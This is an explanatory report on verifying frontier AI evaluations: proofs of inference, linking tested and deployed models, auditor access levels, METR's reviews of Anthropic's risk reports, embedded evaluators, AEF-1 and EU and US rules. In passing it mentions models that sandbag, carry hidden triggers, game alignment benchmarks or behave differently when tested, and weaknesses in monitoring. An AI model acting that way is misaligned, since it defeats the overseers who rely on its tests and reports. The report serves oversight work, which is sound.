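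The time for zkLLM comes from a later test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve as a way for users to check which model answered them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70–95 times. The figures for Sable come from its developer, Solberg, whose *Sable* (2026) also describes FlashProve's design and limits. The two overheads in the table have different baselines, so they don't show which system is faster.

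Proving short answers from an open-weight model now costs little. Suppose a 32-billion-parameter model uses 4,096 tokens on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. At Sable's speed and Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof, proving every answer would take about five hours on one graphics processor and cost $13. The proofs would fill 28 gigabytes. But Sable's proofs reveal some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights completely.

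FlashProve hides the weights, but it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time. By default, it proves only one token, the model's top choice to continue a given text. That is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter, but far too little for an agent. A conversation in FrontierMath can reach 1,000,000 tokens, while even Sable's longest proof covers only 16,384.

Both systems also prove the output of a converted copy of the model, because the proofs require whole-number arithmetic and companies normally run their models with rounded decimals. Solberg found that the converted Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. The converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on MMLU and a mathematics test. A proved score can therefore be close to the original model's score, but the proof doesn't establish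 how close.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the stand-in by checking random samples of the model's ordinary calculation, but its guarantee is weaker. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. The check protects customers against a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, but it doesn't protect readers against an inflated score, because a developer could correct a wrong multiple-choice answer by changing one letter. Song explicitly leaves such small changes out of the system's goals.

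### Connecting the tested model to the deployed one

None of these methods shows that a test is valid. FrontierMath's old answer keys would have given the same wrong scores inside an enclave or with a proof attached. South and colleagues also warn that a developer could train a model for particular benchmarks, prove its scores honestly and serve that same model, even though it might be poor at everything else.

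A verified score alone also doesn't show that customers are using the model that was tested. A company could tune a model for safety, prove that it passes, and then deploy a different one that performs better. South and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

To close this gap, someone has to compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the weights in use. In South and colleagues' design, a customer can pick any past response and demand a proof that weights with the published hash produce it. The provider has to prove only the responses that customers challenge, and it can do so after answering. If it used another model for a share $s$ of its responses, then $k$ random challenges will catch it with a probability of

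$$1-(1-s)^k$$

About 60 challenges give a 95% chance of catching a provider that substitutes 5% of its responses, and about 300 give the same chance if it substitutes 1%. Each successful proof shows only that the committed model can produce the response, not that it did so at the time.

Schnabl and colleagues instead run the deployed model in an enclave too, and the enclave checks the hash and signs every reply. Their design also lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. But the two models can perform differently. In their experiment, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, though part of the gap came from a shorter context. An audit for a dangerous ability could therefore understate what the deployed model can do.

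Products can differ even when their model weights match, as the changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 showed. A proof about the model doesn't cover an agent's scaffold, sandbox or time limit. Auditors can include these in the attested software or the bill of materials, but they then have to check that the deployed product uses the same versions.

### Three levels of access

The technical methods verify a score that someone has already decided to measure. Auditors who want to find out what a model can do, or whether its safeguards work, need to investigate the model themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues) proposed three levels of access, each including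 the one before.

| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can do with the model | Send prompts, read its reasoning, switch filters off, test earlier versions and one without safety training | Train it further on their own data, change how it picks tokens, see token probabilities and filter responses | Read and change its internal values, and inspect the filters themselves |
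| What the developer tells them | System prompt, topics excluded from training, design of the filters, brief statements about its own tests | How it ran its own tests, and the settings used in deployment | Contents of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Questions they can answer | Do the developer's scores hold up? Is the model unable to do a task, or refusing? | Could someone bring out a hidden ability with extra training? How well do the filters resist attack? | Is the model deliberately doing badly? Do the internal records support the public claims? |

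AL1 is enough to repeat an ordinary benchmark, but it can't rule out a dangerous ability, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Extra training under AL2 gives a better estimate of what a determined person could get the model to do. The token probabilities available under AL2 also make some scores more precise. If a model picks the correct letter 70% of the time, an evaluator with AL2 can read that figure directly instead of estimating it by asking repeatedly, as AL1 requires. This removes the variation within a task (the $W$ of the earlier formula). It doesn't work if the model reasons before it answers, since the probability then depends on the reasoning.

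Researchers have used white-box methods on open models to find harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that no outside evaluator had yet tried these methods on a closed model. They consider AL2 achievable for leading companies now. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when a decision to release depends on the result.

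In practice, access has often fallen short of even AL1. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough time to run existing tests but rarely enough to build new ones or repeat those that fail.

The same label can also mean different access in different papers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues, but places the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning at AL2 instead of AL1. A report should therefore give the access level and list what the evaluators received.

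### Protecting the model during an audit

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, with support from Google and input from 39 experts. They name seven risks of outside access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what evaluators learn
- tampering with the model
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
- accidental leaks
- stolen passwords
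- access that continues after the audit

Deeper access generally increases the risk of leaking confidential information. Token probabilities, for example, can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies could also carry one company's methods to another without meaning to.

Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of this with measures that other industries already use. But each measure costs something, and some of them also limit the audit:

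| Measure | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| An interface to the model on the company's servers | Weights never leave the company | The company can see the evaluators' tests |
| Accounts with few permissions that expire automatically | Limits damage from a stolen password | Evaluators can't return later to check a doubtful result |
| Records of everything evaluators do | Helps trace a leak | Reveals the evaluators' methods to the company |
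| On-site reading rooms, escorts and background checks | Internal documents | Staff time on both sides, and delays |
| Confidentiality agreements | Trade secrets | Evaluators may be unable to publish what they found |
| Enclaves | Both the model and the test | Slow computing, and both sides may have to be online together |

For the company, an audit mainly takes up skilled staff time, which is scarce just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms so that the two sides spend less time negotiating. A longer audit can delay the release, or the company may keep working on the model and release a version the evaluators didn't test. Comparing hashes taken at the start of the audit and at release would show whether the weights had changed.

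A company that can't give evaluators more time can partly compensate by giving them deeper access, since token probabilities provide more information from each prompt. More documents help less if evaluators don't have time to read them. Some questions also require a particular kind of access. If a model has been trained to change its behavior in response to a hidden trigger, evaluators who can only send prompts will probably miss it, even if the company gives them all the training data.

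## Choosing outside auditors and setting the rules they work under

Hashes, logs and access let outsiders check that a score is correct. But before releasing a model, a developer usually makes a larger claim, such as that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Someone has to judge whether the scores and other evidence support that claim, and a developer that does this alone is evaluating its own work.

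An outside auditor sets the criteria before looking at the evidence, so nobody can decide afterwards that a bad result didn't matter. The auditor can also ask for missing evidence. Qin and Tong had only public records and had to give up on 110 of the 124 evaluations they tried to replay, whereas an auditor with a contract could have asked the developers for the saved outputs. Even a complete log can't replace the auditor, who publishes a judgement and is accountable for it.

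### How an audit would work

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information and would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if only employees use it.

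Put in order, the proposal's principles give roughly this process:

1. The company and the auditor agree on the scope, the access and the level of assurance, and disclose any financial ties.
2. The auditor chooses the criteria and measures, and doesn't just check the tests that the company selected.
3. The auditor examines the model, its training, the company's use of computing power and its governance records, and interviews staff. If a new problem appears, the auditor can change the scope.
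4. The company can correct factual errors in the draft but can't influence the conclusions.
5. The auditor reports the scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full text. The public may get a summary or a redacted version.
6. The conclusions lapse when a key assumption behind them stops being true, for example after a major change to the model.

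The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much the auditors had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, often about one system | The best current practice, and the suggested baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements, and a wider view of the company's risks | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
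| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter to the findings | Not yet feasible |

"We found no serious problem" means something different at each level. At AAL-1, the company may have had no serious problem or may have had one it didn't mention.

The proposal also calls for standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Suppose a model is borderline, and each competent auditor has a 40% chance of approving it. A company that privately hires three auditors and publishes only the best verdict has a $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%, chance of getting an approval to publish, even if every auditor is honest. A public register of audits, with an entry made before each one starts, would expose the unpublished audits, just as preregistration exposes unreported runs.

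Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that could win business from mandatory audits, including METR, Apollo Research and an AI insurance company. This is a reason to look closely at the proposal's rules on independence, though it doesn't make the design wrong.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its own models. One section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, is low. The argument consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Several are that harmful tendencies are unlikely or would do little expected harm, and two are that safeguards would probably limit the damage. Another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could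 go wrong.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company, without altering any conclusion.

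Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An auditor can consistently agree with a conclusion and reject the argument for it. Let $p$ be the chance, before the assessment, that the risk is high. Let $m$ be the chance that the assessment misses a high risk, and $f$ the chance that it raises a false alarm. If the assessment reports a low risk, the chance that the risk is in fact high is

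$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

This example uses invented values of 10% for $p$ and 5% for $f$. If the assessment misses only 10% of high risks, a reassuring result lowers the chance of a high risk from 10% to 1.2%. If it misses 70%, the chance falls only to 7.6%. A reassuring result from weak methods therefore changes readers' beliefs little, and their confidence has to come from other evidence, which for METR was the models' limited capabilities.

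That reason will stop applying if the company trains a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. METR's verdict therefore needs an expiry condition of the kind *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, such as requiring a new review whenever a model passes a stated capability level.

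The internal version also changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring, meaning the company's checks on what its models do when employees use them. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but leaving them out still made the monitoring look stronger. Readers of the public report know this only because METR saw the examples and could publish its conclusions.

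A second case shows how a review can lead to corrections without hiding the first judgement. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, with an appendix explaining the differences. If METR had published only the updated review, readers could not have seen which problems it had originally found.

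### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks can arise while the company is using an unreleased model. Many risks also depend on the controls around the model, such as whether the monitors cover every use. Apollo Research has a stake in this argument because it is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator. But METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring support the argument, since no test of the model alone could have revealed a weakness in the monitoring.

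Embedded evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In September 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies had called for such arrangements, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and several leaders and staff of evaluation organisations.

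| Subject | What the letter asks for |
|---|---|
| Independence | No AI company owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it, or makes its pay depend on its findings |
| Range of views | Companies embed several organisations, which may say where they disagree |
| Transparency | Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board |
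| Protection | Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding continues after them |
| Access | Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, except for sensitive customer data |

The letter allows redactions only for a limited time and to protect certain interests: intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also from September, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months. The assessment would first cover how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned.

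Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that the team has six people, that Anthropic gave them hardware and office space, and that the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

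The main objection to treating such access as sufficient is in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which examines how to make the results useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. METR's next two publications on Anthropic illustrate the difficulty. They concern how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Such a speed-up could leave less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour.

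| | October review of misalignment risk | November assessment of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto or redact | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed details that it said were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. That reason is plausible, and the letter's exception for intellectual property might cover the redactions. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure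 how to combine it, which is when readers would most want to examine the evidence themselves.

METR reduced this problem by negotiating the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust. A second evaluator with the same access could help further by reading the redacted evidence and publishing whether it agrees with METR's conclusions. This is a practical reason to involve several organisations, as the letter requests.

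The deeper access produced a sharper finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. When a company can revise its thresholds, an auditor has to state which version the verdict uses, and ideally give a verdict under both the old and new versions.

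### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum also has a standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which includes a checklist of questions for evaluators to answer about each evaluation. Section 2.2 bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts of interest clearly. The standard is voluntary. Early adopters include METR, Transluce (an AI research organisation) and SecureBio (which evaluates biological risks). METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

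*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 3 December 2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps, comparing it with conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine. Bak-Coleman had earlier criticised the forum's members for their ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees, and people involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1.

Bak-Coleman's clearest objection is to the checklist question about whether any of the evaluation's staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that METR had answered no in an assessment of Anthropic although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. However, his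 source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist question didn't cover them.

The general duty in section 2.4 is wide enough to cover recent jobs, past consulting and job offers, but the specific questions leave gaps, and busy evaluators tend to disclose only what a form asks for. In another of Bak-Coleman's examples, a person who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention it. Adding a time limit and a question about job talks would fix this with little extra work. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, calling for cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. A long period would make it harder to find qualified staff, since many people who understand these systems learned about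 them at the companies.

A second gap is that a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking section 2.2, which covers only the developer under evaluation. Section 2.4 would still require disclosure of the competitor's stake. Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an embedded assessor in November. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, but he notes that the public announcements don't show whether it has any control over the company. The forum's own letter is stricter than AEF-1 on this point, since it rules out ownership or governance by frontier AI companies in general.

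The objection about donors is harder to settle. Bak-Coleman imagines a wealthy person who owns shares in an AI company and also funds, through a charity, the organisation that evaluates it. No question in the checklist would reveal this. Evaluators may not know what their donors own, so a workable rule would have to require anyone who provides more than a stated share of the budget to declare any large holdings in AI companies.

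Even with full disclosure, an embedded evaluator depends on the company for access and may not be invited back after a harsh report. The letter asks for protection against retaliation and for continued funding, but not for continued access. Contracts can help by setting the length of the engagement before the evaluator finds anything. The table gives invented examples of terms that a developer and an auditor could agree on.

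| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The company proposes the tests | The auditor chooses them and registers them before starting |
| Missing evidence | The company sends what it thinks relevant | The auditor publishes a list of refused requests |
| Publication | The company can veto the report | The company can redact named kinds of information within 30 days, and the auditor says which conclusions depend on them |
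| Payment | Due when the company accepts the report | Due on fixed dates, whatever the findings |
| Future access | The company decides after reading the report | Two years, which the company can't shorten because of a finding |
| Expiry | None | The verdict lapses when the company starts using a more capable model |

Other proposals would change who pays the auditors. Tech Policy Press published a plan for frontier AI companies to pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Auditors would then depend less on any single company, though they would still depend on the industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. The paper objects that companies now either produce the evaluations themselves or choose the outside vendors.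 If a clearinghouse assigned the auditors, companies would find it much harder to get a favourable one, and an auditor could publish a harsh report without losing its next job.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most developed binding rules. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and assess and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't expressly require developers to hire outside evaluators.

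Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories must run evaluations with high scientific rigour, including reproducibility, and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. They must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is reasonable while auditors are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the profession grow.

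The AI Office has begun to work out which evaluators count as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed system for scoring evaluators. Evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Feedback was positive overall, though participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence. The office describes the report as its current view, which may change. Like section 2.2 of AEF-1, the published summary covers influence by the provider but doesn't mention competitors.

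The Commission can also evaluate models itself. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), the Act gives it access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules from this spring would specify that these include the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access the company's employees have. Because the law grants this access, official evaluators don't depend on the company to invite them back.

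The United States has many proposals but no comparable national system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans. Some proposals would require audits of particular uses of AI. Others would license private organisations to certify models, create a single testing body, let a government agency approve models before release, or embed evaluators in companies. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California is seeking mandatory audits while its lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

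A law that requires outside audits can achieve little if its scope is wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. That law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

The federal government also has a secret framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages of records that the government released in September after a lawsuit, and says they revealed very little. Secrecy may keep developers from preparing for the tests. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the criteria are sensible or whether officials apply them equally to every company.

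| Rule or document | Status | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Not expressly required |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance | Required, with exceptions |
| AI Office's scoring of evaluators | Proposed | Would define who is qualified and independent |
| EU rules on the Commission's access | Draft in April 2026 | Would give official evaluators deep access |
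| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Pledge by companies | Companies promise to work with them |
| New York City's hiring law | Binding, for one use of AI | Required |
| AEF-1 and the embedding letter | Voluntary | Set conditions for their work |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* and the clearinghouse | Proposed | Would organise, accredit or fund them |

NIST's draft guidance and the NAAIMES document are voluntary too, and they cover how to run tests more than who should run them.

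### What testing laboratories can teach

Industries that test food, steel or medical samples dealt with a similar problem by accrediting laboratories. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for a laboratory's competence and impartiality. An accreditation body sends assessors, who examine the staff, equipment, methods and records and watch tests in progress. A laboratory that passes is accredited only for a list of named tests, so accreditation to measure lead in water doesn't cover measuring bacteria.

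Much of this would suit organisations that run AI benchmarks:

| What a laboratory must do | Equivalent in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Validate its methods | Check that the scorer passes correct answers and fails empty ones |
| Control equipment and conditions | Fix software versions, memory and time limits |
| Keep technical records | Save complete logs, including failed runs |
| Evaluate the uncertainty of measurements | Report standard errors and say what they cover |
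| Compare results with other laboratories | Test the same open-weight model as other evaluators |

The comparison between laboratories is especially useful. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and calculates for each one

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the laboratory's result, $X$ is the accepted value and $\sigma$ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a $z$ beyond 3 in either direction means that the laboratory has to find out what went wrong. LLaMA 65B's scores on MMLU would have failed such a test immediately. Two harnesses gave about 63.65% on average and the third gave 48.8%. With an acceptable spread of 1 point, the third has a $z$ of about −15. The test can't say which harness is right.

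AI evaluators have no reference standard for how dangerous a model is, as laboratories do for weight. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about auditing and verification before the science can support them. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She adds that it's hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

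Accreditation would therefore work best for narrow, repeatable tests, such as running a named benchmark on a named model. Certifying that an organisation can judge catastrophic risk would be premature, because assessors would have no agreed method to compare its work with. METR's review of Anthropic required judgement about an argument with eight claims, some about things nobody can yet measure well. Such a review is closer to the work of a financial auditor, who also has to decide whether to believe a company's account of itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes both an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees public companies' auditors. The new overseer could reopen a sample of past audits, examine the unpublished evidence, and withdraw accreditation from auditors whose conclusions didn't follow from that evidence.
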